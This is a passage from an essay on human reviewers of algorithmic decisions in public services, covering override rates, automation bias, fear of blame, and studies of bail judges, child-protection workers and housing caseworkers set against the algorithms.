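A very low override rate limits how many mistakes reviewers can have corrected. Reviewers who change 0.58% of decisions can't have corrected mistakes in more than 0.58% of them. If 5% of Polish profiles were wrong (an invented figure), the counsellors' overrides fixed at most about 12% of the mistakes. A high rate doesn't prove that reviewers corrected any mistakes, since all the overrides could themselves be mistakes.

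To learn more, an agency needs to know which decisions were wrong, including those the reviewer left alone. It could have experienced staff decide a random sample of cases again from the full facts, without seeing the software's output or the reviewer's decision. The sample would have to be large, because in 400 of the cases above, only about 20 decisions would be wrong and the first reviewer would have caught about four, too few to measure her skill with any precision. The agency would also need to record whether each override helped or hurt the person, and to have reviewers decide some cases without the software to find out how often they would have agreed with it anyway.

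All of this depends on what counts as a wrong decision. In the housing example, the software gives the place to household B because B would gain more from it. A reviewer who gives it to household A, which is worse off, has made a mistake if the agency judges decisions by the expected number of returns to homelessness, but has corrected one if the agency gives enough weight to severity of need. An audit that uses the software's objective will count every override based on need as an error, unless the override also improves the predicted result.

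Assamidanov and Powell judge overrides in Georgia by whether the parolee was arrested again within three years. Parolees whom officers supervised more strictly than recommended were 5 to 8 percentage points less likely to be arrested, while more lenient supervision made no detectable difference. Officers chose whom to treat differently, so part of the first result may reflect those choices rather than the supervision. Arrests also don't measure whether a lenient override let a parolee keep a job or look after a sick parent.

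### Reasons for overriding

An agency that wants to know whether hardship changed any decisions also has to ask reviewers why they overrode the system. Among the systems in the table, only the Polish one is known to have required a written reason. The published figure counts the changes but doesn't break down the reasons counsellors gave. In its training material, the ministry told counsellors that they could change a profile when a person's attitude didn't match his answers, which tests for dishonesty rather than need.

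Other researchers have had to guess at reviewers' reasons from who received overrides. In Georgia, parolees whose release conditions concerned mental health or substance abuse were about 2 percentage points more likely to get a lenient override. Assamidanov and Powell suggest that officers were responding to complex needs. That may be right, but people with an earlier parole revocation were about 9 points more likely to get leniency, which hardship doesn't obviously explain. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe similar research on sentencing in Virginia, where a defendant's age, marital status, employment and race all predicted departures from the software's advice. A judge who gives an employed man a shorter sentence may be thinking of the family he supports or of his lower risk, and the statistics fit either explanation.

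The clearest example of hardship affecting a result comes from the Polish interviews. The questionnaire had no answer for homelessness, so staff at one job centre made sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile, the group that got almost no help, whatever the software calculated.

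## Why do reviewers mostly go along with the system?

Reviewers accept many outputs because they agree with them. It is harder to explain why they also accept decisions they would not have made on their own. Researchers have found several causes, including lapses of attention and fear of blame, and most of these could discourage any kind of override.

The causes that lead reviewers to go along with the system probably discourage compassion more than they discourage correcting mistakes. A reviewer can often prove a mistake from the file, for example with a payslip that contradicts the recorded income. Hardship is often not recorded in the file, and a reviewer who acts on it also has to persuade her supervisor that it ought to count. This is an inference from how the causes work, because the main experiments did not compare compassionate overrides with overrides that correct mistakes.

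### Missing what the software doesn't flag

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking, or to miss what it does not flag. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students watch gauges in a simulated flight task and gave some of them a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed about 41% of the events it failed to report, while students without it missed about 3% of the same events. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time, even though gauges they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

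Experience only partly protects reviewers from following wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

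The students and the radiologists had the correct evidence in front of them, but a caseworker reviewing household C, the family fleeing violence, has a form on which the violence isn't recorded. If people overlook a gauge on the screen, they seem even less likely to look for a fact that is missing from the form.

Other researchers doubt that officials defer to machines more than to human experts. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants assessed school teachers with the help of a performance prediction that other evidence contradicted. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the experiments. In the second experiment, they were more likely to follow a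 prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence.

Members of the public showed selective adherence, but the 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment did not. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the then-recent childcare benefits scandal had made Dutch officials more alert to discrimination. Their result on automation bias also conflicts less with the cockpit experiment than it appears to. Skitka and colleagues compared people who had advice with people who had none, while Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared two sources of advice, and people may defer to both.

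Some evidence suggests that serving officials are selective too. *‘Just like I thought’* reports an experiment in which Dutch police officers used a realistic mock predictive policing system. They trusted and followed recommendations that matched their intuitive professional judgment, and explaining the recommendations did not change their trust. Officers like these could reject a faulty recommendation. But if a benefits official already thinks that claimants exaggerate their troubles, a refusal from the software will look right to him, and he has no reason to ask about this claimant's troubles.

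### Seeing the answer first

Reviewers usually see the output before they have formed a view, and an early number can pull later judgments towards it even when the number is meaningless. Psychologists call this anchoring. In *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (2006), Englich, Mussweiler and Strack had German legal professionals roll a pair of dice before sentencing an imaginary shoplifter. The dice were loaded to total either three or nine. Those who rolled three gave an average sentence of 5.3 months, and those who rolled nine gave 7.8.

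A risk score is better evidence than a roll of the dice, so it's reasonable for a reviewer to move some way towards it. But the score may also affect how she reads everything else. One explanation of anchoring is that people who consider a number start by thinking of facts that fit it. A reviewer who has just read "repeated non-attendance, stop payment" may see the letter about the brother's funeral as one more excuse, though she might have believed it if she had read it first. The dice experiment doesn't test this, because it measured sentence lengths, not sympathy.

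Anchoring isn't inevitable either. In Lee and colleagues' college admissions experiment, the score officers saw had no detectable effect on their decisions.

### Leaving the worst recommendations alone

In 2021, Sele and Chugunova ran an experiment with 292 students at ETH Zurich to test whether people catch bad outputs. They summarise the results in *Putting a Human in the Loop* on Oxford Law Blogs. The students predicted how well other people had done in a maths test from short personal profiles, and could get an estimate from a statistical model or from earlier human participants. The researchers had chosen human estimates that nearly matched the model's and told the students that both sources were equally accurate on average.

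When students had to accept the estimate as it stood, 66% preferred the algorithm. Letting them adjust it raised that share by 7 percentage points, and students who could adjust it also felt more confident in their predictions. But their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. They tended to change estimates with large errors less often, and by less, than estimates with small errors. This was true whether the estimates came from the model or from people.

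The experiment doesn't establish why this happened, but the profiles suggest a reason. Suppose a pupil with an excellent record did badly because she was ill on the day of the test. The model would predict a high score, and a reviewer who saw only the same profile would find that prediction sensible. Large errors may be most common for people whose lives don't match their records. If so, a reviewer who sees only the record is least likely to intervene for the people who most need it. Sele and Chugunova say the result may depend on the reviewer's expertise and on whether she can see and understand the information the algorithm used.

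### Whose mistake will it be?

A reviewer can notice that an output is wrong for the person and still accept it, because changing it exposes her to blame. The best evidence on this comes from *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025), a study of about 131,000 real bail cases in Kentucky between 2011 and 2013. Within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival in jail, a court officer described the case to a judge by phone, and the judge decided on bail in a few minutes. The officer could tell the judge whether a points-based tool had rated the defendant's risk of missing court or being rearrested as low, moderate or high.

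In June 2011, a new state law recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money bail. The law did not change how the tool calculated risk, so Albright could separate the effect of the advice from the effect of the information. She compared defendants just below the line between moderate and high risk with those just above it, before and after the law. She estimates that the recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40% among cases near the line. This is smaller than the raw increase because she allowed for the law also making it compulsory to discuss the risk level, which judges had previously used in about 80% of cases.

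Albright explains the result with a model of what a decision costs the judge. Let $q$ be the chance that a defendant stays in jail if the judge demands money, and $D$ the cost to the judge of detaining him. Let $p$ be the chance that he misses court or is rearrested if she releases him without money bail, and $M$ the cost to her if he does. She demands money when

$$q\,D < p\,M, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{q\,D}{M}.$$

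Suppose $q = 0.5$, $D = 1$ and $M = 5$, so the judge demands money from anyone whose risk is above 10%. If the recommendation halves $M$, because she can now say that she followed the legislature's advice, the threshold rises to 20%. She then releases a defendant with a 15% risk without demanding money, although she has learned nothing new about him.

The data fit this model, but Albright did not measure blame directly. Judges may also have followed the recommendation because the legislature had made it state policy, without thinking about their own reputations. Her supporting evidence is anecdotal. She cites New York judges who routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. A school therapist described the opposite pressure when software rates someone as high risk: "you're just going to let them go?"

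Fear of blame works against mercy in particular because mistaken leniency is easier to see than mistaken harshness. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, gives the example of Keith White, who was arrested in Kentucky in 2018 on drug, gun and traffic charges. The judge set bail at $7,500, which he couldn't pay, and he spent 83 days in jail before his trial. If she had released him and he had disappeared, her mistake would have been obvious. As it is, nobody can find out whether he would have come to court, so nobody can show that she was wrong.

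The Kentucky law pushed against this imbalance by recommending leniency, but its effect was limited. Before the law, judges had released only 32% of defendants without money bail. Even a 50% increase, which was Albright's estimate before she allowed for the other change, would leave about half of the defendants facing a demand for money despite the recommendation. A recommendation can also protect officials who are harsh just as easily. If the software advises refusal, an official who refuses can point to the software, while one who makes an exception for a sick tenant has to defend that decision alone.

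### Paperwork for rejecting, none for accepting

A form can make disagreeing more work than agreeing, as it did for the Polish counsellors who had to justify any change. Campaigners make a similar complaint about Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), a tool that the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses in immigration enforcement. It suggests which cases staff should consider next and for what action. According to Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK* (2025), the tool's recommendations inform decisions about detention, removal and the denial of services. Caseworkers must give a reason when they reject a recommendation but not when they accept one. They also have longer to revise a rejection than an acceptance.

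The Home Office describes the tool differently, according to the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), a ruling by Britain's information regulator in an earlier dispute over what the department had to disclose. The department said that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and sets no targets for accepting or rejecting them. It also said that IPIC only helps decide which case to work on, and that accepting a recommendation does not by itself cause any action. The ICO accepted this account after reading the unredacted documents, but it was deciding whether the department could keep parts of them secret and did not examine how caseworkers behave.

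Both descriptions can be true. A manager may sincerely tell staff to reject bad recommendations while the form makes each rejection take longer. If a written reason takes ten minutes, a caseworker who rejects six recommendations in a day spends an hour writing them. To find out how much this matters, the Home Office would have to compare rejection rates with and without the requirement to give a reason. In Kentucky, judges also had to give a reason for departing from the recommendation, but two words such as "flight risk" were enough.

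Agencies have a good reason to ask officials to explain their overrides, since a written reason lets someone check whether an official is acting out of prejudice. But some overrides are harder to justify than others. If the system has the wrong person, one line is enough: "Wrong person, see passport." A caseworker who wants to spare a woman because her mother is dying may have to obtain proof, and then argue that the guidance allows the illness to count. If only overrides need a reason, the caseworker can accept the system's decision without explaining why the illness didn't matter.

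Privacy International raises a further problem with a related tool, which the Home Office uses in its quarterly reviews of migrants who wear GPS ankle tags. The tool typically recommends either keeping the tag or replacing it with a device that isn't fitted to the body, and reviewers can only accept or reject the recommendation. A reviewer who thinks a man's poor health calls for some other arrangement cannot choose one.

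### Supervisors and caseloads

Reviewers are also employees. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child protection hotline workers use a score from 1 to 20 to help decide which reports to investigate. The score predicts the chance that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami and colleagues interviewed these workers and watched them do their jobs. Workers often knew things that the score could not reflect, such as details of the allegation or a caller's possible motive. They were also mainly concerned with whether the child was safe now, not with what might happen over two years.

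Some of the reviewers interviewed went along with scores they disagreed with. They felt pressure from the organisation not to override the tool too often, and they worried about how managers would see a record of disagreement. Interviews can't show how often this happened or how many decisions it changed, but they show that a worker can have the relevant fact, understand what it means and still not act on it. More training in spotting the tool's errors would not help such a worker.

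In these cases, the compassionate decision isn't obvious. An investigation can rescue a child, but it can also frighten a family whose only problem is poverty. A worker who disagrees with the score, in either direction, has to defend an impression of the call to a supervisor who has the score but didn't hear the caller.

Heavy caseloads make all of this worse. In a 2010 review of research on automation, Parasuraman and Manzey found that both experts and beginners monitor a system poorly when other tasks compete for their attention. Time also limits which problems a reviewer can discover. Suppose an official has 60 files to review in a seven-hour day, which gives her seven minutes for each. She can spot a wrong date of birth in that time. But a 20-minute call to ask why a tenant fell behind with the rent takes as long as almost three files, and she has to decide whether to make it before she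 knows if there is anything to find.

### The moral crumple zone

Such a reviewer can be blamed when the system fails. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares human operators to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that an operator can absorb blame in a similar way, protecting the technology and the organisation behind it, despite having had little control over what happened. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel showed that the system had sent a signal to close a valve, and operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, when it was actually stuck open. Accounts of the accident nonetheless put much of the blame on the operators.

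An agency can put a benefits official or a caseworker in the same position by insisting that a person always decides. The Home Office told the man who asked about IPIC that "the final decision always rests with the caseworker". That may correctly describe who has the power, but it also makes the caseworker responsible for a result that she may have had a few minutes to consider, using information that someone else selected.

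Elish's argument seems to conflict with Albright's. If reviewers get the blame whatever they do, following the recommendation gives them no protection, and they might as well use their own judgment. But the two arguments probably apply to different audiences. After a public scandal, the agency can blame the official who signed the decision. Before any scandal, her supervisor is far more likely to ask why she departed from the software than why she agreed with it.

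Elish's idea does more to explain why agencies tolerate reviewers who can do little but comply than why an individual reviewer complies. A reviewer who never changes a decision still gives the agency someone to blame when one goes wrong. An agency that wants her mainly for that has little reason to pay for the longer telephone calls, or to let her decide that a dying mother counts.

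## When people depart from the recommendation, who benefits?

A reviewer who departs from a recommendation may help the person in front of her, harm him, or help him but leave someone else worse off. An official who gives a flat to a sick tenant takes it from the next family on the list, and a judge who overrides a risk score may be jailing a man whom the software recommended releasing. Researchers have tried to measure the results in bail courts, child protection and homelessness services. They have to choose which outcome counts as a good decision, and some outcome measures don't capture need or mercy at all.

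### Bail judges against the algorithm

The results for bail are discouraging. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic American city between 2016 and 2020. A points-based tool scored each defendant's risk of misconduct (missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ended) and then recommended release or detention.

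In every 100 cases, the tool recommended detention for about 16 defendants, and about nine of them went free anyway. It recommended release for the other 84, but about ten of them stayed in jail, including some who couldn't pay the bail the judge had set. Overrides therefore went against defendants slightly more often than in their favour. Homeless defendants were less common among those released against the recommendation and more common among those jailed against it. These comparisons don't adjust for criminal records or other differences, but they show no sign that judges used their discretion to protect people in hardship.

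It is hard to tell whether the overrides were mistakes, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. A lenient judge may also see more misconduct than a strict one simply because she releases riskier people. Angelova and colleagues handle the difference in leniency by comparing each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she releases 80% of defendants, they ask how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest scores. For judge $j$, the difference is

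$$\Delta_j = M_j - M_{s(j)},$$

where $M_j$ is the misconduct rate among the people she released and $M_{s(j)}$ is the rate among the people the algorithm would have released. The cut-off score $s(j)$ is the one that gives the algorithm her release rate. A positive $\Delta_j$ means that she predicted misconduct less well than the algorithm.

The researchers had to estimate $M_{s(j)}$ because the algorithm would have released some people whom the judge detained. They could do this because the court assigned judges to cases almost at random within each shift, so the judges saw similar defendants. For example, among defendants whose scores are at or below some cut-off, one judge might release 80% and see misconduct from 12% of those she releases, while another might release 90% and see it from 13%. Extending a line through these two points gives 14% for a judge who releases the whole group.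 That is also the algorithm's misconduct rate at this cut-off, since it would release the whole group too. The researchers fitted a line like this through the results of all 62 judges, and did the same for a range of cut-offs.

Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. The version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* has the same split. The misconduct rate among people released by the average judge was 2.4 percentage points higher than under the algorithm. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, although this figure has a standard error of 14 percentage points.

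The study also finds that releasing everyone would have lowered the misconduct rate among released defendants from 15.9% to 14.7%. This mostly shows how poorly the judges chose whom to detain, not that detention caused crime. They released 83 of every 100 defendants, and about 13 of those 83 missed court or faced a new arrest. If they had released all 100, the number would have been about 15, so one or two more people would have committed misconduct and 17 fewer would have been in jail.

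### What the better judges did

Estimates for individual judges were too noisy to show exactly which ones made up the 10%. For the comparisons that follow, the researchers called a judge high-skill if the estimated probability that she did worse than the algorithm was below 90%. Even a judge with an 80% chance of being worse would count as high-skill, so the comparisons are between judges with at least a 90% estimated chance of being worse than the algorithm and all other judges.

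The two groups of judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and gave similar weight to the facts it used. They were also similar in experience, sex, race and political party, though former police officers were less likely to be in the better group. The groups differed in how they used facts that the algorithm didn't have.

The weaker judges were less likely to release defendants who had no telephone number or whose address was in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. At the same level of risk, they set money bail about 10 percentage points more often. The better judges were more likely to release people on conditions such as treatment for drug or alcohol problems (by 9 points) or supervision before trial (by 13 points).

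Weaker judges also reacted to other people's crimes. After they heard a case in which a defendant on release faced a new charge of homicide or another serious violent offence, their release rates for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 points over the next four shifts. The better judges showed no detectable change. Across all judges, non-white defendants bore most of the effect. This resembles the effect of the football results on juvenile sentences in Louisiana, except that here some judges seemed able to resist it.

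In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the better ones said they gave more weight to mental health, addiction and financial resources. The weaker ones gave more weight to demographic facts, especially race. NBER's summary of the study, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), draws the hopeful conclusion that a skilled person working with an algorithm can do better than the algorithm alone.

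The judges who said they considered defendants' circumstances were also better at predicting misconduct, which is good news for anyone who wants officials to consider them. But by the study's measure, attention to a defendant's addiction improves a decision only if it helps the judge predict what the defendant will do. The rent software treats a tenant's illness the same way. These judges also had little chance to learn about anyone's life. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video link and generally lasted less than five minutes. The study therefore can't show what a judge might have learned by listening.

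### Mercy as a prediction error

Suppose a defendant is the only person who can look after his two young children. His risk of misconduct is 30%, and the judge releases him for the children's sake. At her release rate, the algorithm would have released someone with a 15% risk instead. Her decision adds 0.15 to the expected number of defendants who commit misconduct, and the study counts that as a lack of skill. If he turns up to court and stays out of trouble, he counts the same as anyone else who did. Whether or not he commits misconduct, the study doesn't count the effect on his children.

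Angelova and colleagues have a good reason for measuring decisions this way. The law in this city lets bail judges consider a fact only if it bears on the risk of misconduct, and the paper gives family status as an example of an objective the law doesn't permit. A judge who released the father for his children's sake would be going against her instructions. The researchers also considered whether the weaker judges might have been pursuing other aims. They found similar results when they divided defendants by race, age, education and severity of the charge, but didn't report a comparison of parents with other defendants.

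A rough calculation suggests that hidden mercy can't fully explain why the judges did worse. With 83 releases per 100 cases, a gap of 2.4 percentage points means about two extra people who commit misconduct. Defendants released against the algorithm's advice were about 15 percentage points more likely to commit misconduct than those released in line with it. At that difference in risk, it would take about 13 merciful releases per 100 cases to produce two extra people, but only about nine defendants in 100 were released against the algorithm's advice. Merciful releases would have to be much riskier than the average release against that advice to account for the whole gap. The reactions to unrelated crimes also look more like error than mercy.

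A different measure could still change the conclusion about leniency. The same paper estimates that automating release decisions would prevent about 300 offences a year and save $2.8 million, or roughly $9,300 per offence. It also estimates that releasing everyone would free about 1,950 more people a year and bring in $58 million in earnings and government benefits, or roughly $30,000 per person. The researchers used the lowest available cost for each type of offence, so these figures may make release look better than it is. Taken at face value, though, they put the cost of a typical offence below that of detaining one more person. A study that scored judges on total cost would treat many lenient overrides as improvements because it would include what the defendant loses, though it would still omit the effects on his children.

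### A trial with and without the score

The best evidence on whether a score improves a judge's decisions comes from the randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which the judge departed from about 30% of recommendations. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases from the trial in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* The judge received the score in a random selection of cases and chose between cash bail and release on a signature, which requires no deposit.

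The researchers counted two kinds of error. A false negative is a defendant whom the judge released on a signature and who then faced a new arrest. A false positive is a defendant who had to post cash bail but would have stayed out of trouble without it. They combined the two into a single measure of loss,

$$R = \text{FN} + \ell \cdot \text{FP},$$

where FN and FP are the shares of all cases with each error, and $\ell$ is how bad needless cash bail is compared with a release that ends in a new arrest.

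Nobody can observe a false positive directly, because nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released. But random assignment lets the researchers work out how the score changes the number of false positives. Suppose that 75 of every 100 defendants would stay out of trouble if released on a signature. That number should be about the same with and without the score, because the cases that got a score were chosen at random. If the judge releases 60 of these 75 without the score and 57 with it, the score has led to needless cash bail for three more of every 100 defendants.

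Comparing the judge with the score acting alone is harder, because the trial had no cases that the score decided by itself. When the score recommended release and the judge demanded cash, no one could observe what would have happened if the judge had followed the score. Ben-Michael and colleagues could therefore calculate only the best and worst results the score might have had.

| Comparison | Needless cash bail | Release followed by a new arrest |
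|---|---|---|
| Judge with the score, against judge alone | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Score alone, against judge alone | More | No significant difference overall |
| Llama 3 alone, against judge alone | More | Generally no significant difference |

Seeing the score made the judge agree with it about 6 percentage points more often, but it didn't make her decisions detectably more accurate. The score on its own was harsher than the judge, and so was Llama 3, an older language model from Meta, when given the same facts that go into the score. The paper describes its results as an illustration of the method because they cover only around 40% of the cases in the trial.

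This result and the one from the mid-Atlantic city, where the algorithm beat most judges, can both be true because the two studies measured different things. Angelova and colleagues held each judge's release rate fixed, so they tested only whether the judge or the algorithm ranked defendants by risk more accurately. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the actual recommendations, which depend on both the ranking and the threshold someone chose. A tool could rank people well and still recommend cash bail for far too many of them. The Wisconsin judge may have helped defendants mainly by being more lenient than the tool's designers, rather than by knowing more about each person.

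Whether that leniency was right depends on $\ell$, which measures how bad needless cash bail is compared with a release that ends in a new arrest. The data favour the judge over the score if $\ell$ is at least 1.78. Below that, they don't clearly favour either, and they don't favour the score alone at any value from 0.01 to 100. A reader who thinks cash bail does great harm can choose a large $\ell$, so the analysis can take some account of a defendant's interests. However, like the benefits office with its single threshold, it applies the same $\ell$ to everyone, whether or not a defendant has children to look after. It also counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would otherwise have offended, even if the bail did nothing to prevent the offence.

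### Pairing a person with a tool

Bail could be an unusual case, so it helps to look at other fields. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than whichever was better alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people made decisions, while tasks that involved creating content tended to show gains.

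Their most useful finding for an agency is that adding a person to the AI tended to produce better results than either alone when people were better to begin with, and worse results than the AI alone when the AI was better. This makes sense if people who know more than the software also know when to ignore it. Angelova and colleagues' results fit the pattern, since the typical judge predicted misconduct less well than the algorithm and her overrides made the results worse.

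An agency can't tell from this pattern whether reviewers would do better at noticing need. The review could only include experiments that scored performance numerically, which usually means each task had an answer the researchers could check, and the choice between household A and household B has no such answer.

### Wrong scores and racial gaps in Allegheny County

Child protection workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use the 1-to-20 score that some of them felt pressure to follow when making decisions. For a time, a technical fault caused the software to miscalculate some of the information about families' past contact with child welfare services and show workers the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when departing from it required a supervisor's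 approval.

The workers didn't need unusual insight to do this, because they could look up the correct information in the county's data systems, as *The State of AI Ethics Report* (October 2020) explains in its summary. The result is good evidence that people with independent access to the facts can catch a malfunction. It is weaker evidence about need, because the researchers judged the workers' decisions against the score that the tool should have shown. A worker who disagreed with a correctly calculated score because she had heard something alarming in the caller's voice would get no credit.

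In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) estimated that if the same county had followed the tool alone, the gap between the shares of Black and white children whose families it investigated would have been 20 percentage points. With workers making the decisions, the gap was 9 points. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) attributes the reduction to workers overriding erroneous decisions. The team repeated its calculations with updated data from the county in an *Extended Analysis* (2022), and the main finding held.

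A smaller gap probably benefits Black families, who faced more investigations, but the rates alone don't prove it. If the extra families who would have been investigated under the tool's recommendations included children in danger, the workers reduced the gap partly by missing those children. To find out, researchers would need to know what happened to the children.

Reviewers don't reliably reduce unfairness in other fields. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports an experiment in which 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. Some used a system that discriminated, and others used one programmed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either, so their oversight didn't prevent the discrimination. Decisions made with the fair system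 showed less gender bias but still reflected the participants' own biases.

The participants in that experiment saw an applicant's details and a recommendation, whereas the Allegheny workers knew the local families' histories, the caller's account and how the tool tended to behave. In later interviews, the participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override recommendations. The experiment was designed to detect unequal treatment of groups, so approving a loan because a borrower's child was ill would not have affected that measure unless such borrowers were more common in one group than another.

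### Fewer injured children in Colorado

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) used a measure that comes much closer to need. They ran a randomised trial in a large Colorado county whose child protection service used a tool similar to Allegheny's. Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning, read out new reports of suspected abuse or neglect, and agreed on which families to investigate. For a random selection of households, the team could see the tool's score, which again predicted the child's removal from home.

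The trial followed 4,681 children from November 2020, using hospital records from across the state. The researchers combined six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment, such as injuries and exposure to drugs, into a single index of harm. Children whose teams could see the score did 0.05 standard deviations better on this index, with a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to about 0.10. They had 21% fewer admissions for injuries, or about three fewer for every 100 children, though this result alone is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). The share of children with the worst records of harm fell from about 1.5% to 0.6%, but the researchers had not planned this comparison, so it deserves more caution.

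The teams achieved this without investigating more families overall or investigating high-scoring children more often than before. The score mostly summarised a family's past contact with the service and took no account of the new allegation, so a high score did not always mean that an investigation was needed. A child with a long history might be the subject of a trivial complaint, while a child with no history might have made a clear allegation of sexual abuse, which state law required the team to investigate. Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's past, so they could concentrate on what had changed. Consistent with this, notes from the meetings suggest that teams paid more attention to family structure and recent changes in circumstances when the score was available.

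The trial also found that, without the tool, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-median scores than other children with similar scores. With the tool, the rates were comparable. But the sample included only 170 Black children, and the smallest group in this comparison had 23 children, so the size of the change is very uncertain. Point estimates suggest that Hispanic children, girls and children from poorer families gained more from the tool than others did, but those differences could be due to chance.

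Grimon and Mills estimate that workers with the tool also did better than the tool would have done alone. The law didn't allow an algorithm to decide by itself, so the researchers had to infer how it would have performed rather than test it experimentally. The experimental part of the study randomised access to the score, not the decision to depart from it, so it doesn't test overrides directly. The experiment shows that a group with a score and the freedom to ignore it protected children better than a group without one.

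Hospital admissions are a better measure of need than rearrests. They come from outside the agency, they reflect harm to the child, and they differ from the outcome that the tool predicts. If a team investigates a low-scoring family because a teacher describes a terrified child, and the visit prevents an injury, that benefit can show up in the admissions data. But the data leave out neglected children whom nobody takes to hospital, and the relief of a mother who avoids a needless investigation.

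### Housing places in St. Louis

*Discretionary Trees* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2023) uses records from 2007 to 2014 to examine how caseworkers in St. Louis chose between helping the worst-off household and helping the one that would gain most. The caseworkers had no score or algorithmic recommendation to guide them, so the researchers created a recommendation for comparison by fitting a short set of rules to the caseworkers' own choices. They treated each departure from those rules as discretion.

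One of the rules assigned transitional housing, the more intensive option, to men with a monthly income below about $667 who were under 23 or had called the homelessness hotline before. The rules matched the actual decision for 9,481 of 12,546 households. Among the rest, the researchers focused on 688 households for which the rules predicted a shelter but caseworkers chose transitional housing, and 749 for which the rules predicted transitional housing but caseworkers chose a shelter.

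They then estimated two things for each household. One was vulnerability, using a points system modelled on a questionnaire that homelessness services later adopted. The other was the benefit of transitional housing,

$$\Pr(\text{return to homelessness} \mid \text{shelter}) - \Pr(\text{return to homelessness} \mid \text{transitional housing}),$$

which is the same kind of reduction in risk that favoured household B over household A. To see whether caseworkers had chosen in a pattern, the researchers drew 1,000 random groups of the same size from the households for which the rules predicted the same form of help.

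The households that caseworkers moved up to transitional housing were less vulnerable than the random groups but stood to gain more from the move. Those they moved down to a shelter were also less vulnerable, and gave up about as much as would be expected by chance. So caseworkers seem to have used their discretion to give intensive help where it would do the most good. They did this without seeing any predictions, which suggests considerable skill. They didn't use it to help the worst-off households, which mostly got whatever the simple rules predicted.

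The caseworkers may still have helped the most vulnerable. The rules came from their own decisions, so if they regularly helped people in great need, that practice would be part of the rules and wouldn't count as discretion. The study shows what the exceptions were for. An agency that kept a fixed rule and added human review in the hope of helping household A might find its caseworkers making exceptions for household B instead.

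Both measures also depend on what was in the file. A family like household C, which was fleeing violence that no form recorded, would look less vulnerable than it was. If a caseworker heard its story and gave it transitional housing, the study would record that she favoured a household with less need. Some of the 688 households may have been like this, but probably not many, because a more complex model predicted the caseworkers' choices very well from the recorded facts alone. When given one random household that got transitional housing and one that didn't, the model ranked the first as the more likely recipient 94% of the time. Most of what looked like discretion therefore followed a consistent pattern in those facts.

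## What do the people affected gain from a human decision-maker?

Rearrests, hospital admissions and returns to homelessness can show whether people did better or worse after a human changed a decision. But these measures miss whether anyone listened to an applicant whom the city rightly refused a rent grant because he had ample savings. The city would have refused him with or without a conversation, so any loss from not being heard would be separate from the grant.

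### Why people want a say

Psychologists study this kind of loss as part of procedural justice, or how fair people find the process that led to a result. John Thibaut and Laurens Walker began the research in the 1970s, and Allan Lind and Tom Tyler reviewed it in an influential 1988 book. In a later review, MacCoun (2005) counted more than 600 articles published since that book.

The main finding, explained in the Center for Justice Innovation's *To Be Fair* (2017), is that people prefer to win but accept losing more readily when officials treat them fairly. *To Be Fair* lists four elements of fair treatment: respect, voice (a chance to tell one's side), neutrality, and help in understanding the process. The American Judges Association's *Procedural Fairness and Public Satisfaction* has a similar list, but its fourth element is trust in the authority.

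Neutrality may not be what people care about most, though software has a good claim to it because identical forms get identical scores. According to *How Do the Courts Create Popular Legitimacy*, the public's view of a court's legitimacy depends mainly on whether its judges seem trustworthy and concerned about people, and less on whether they act neutrally and let people give their side.

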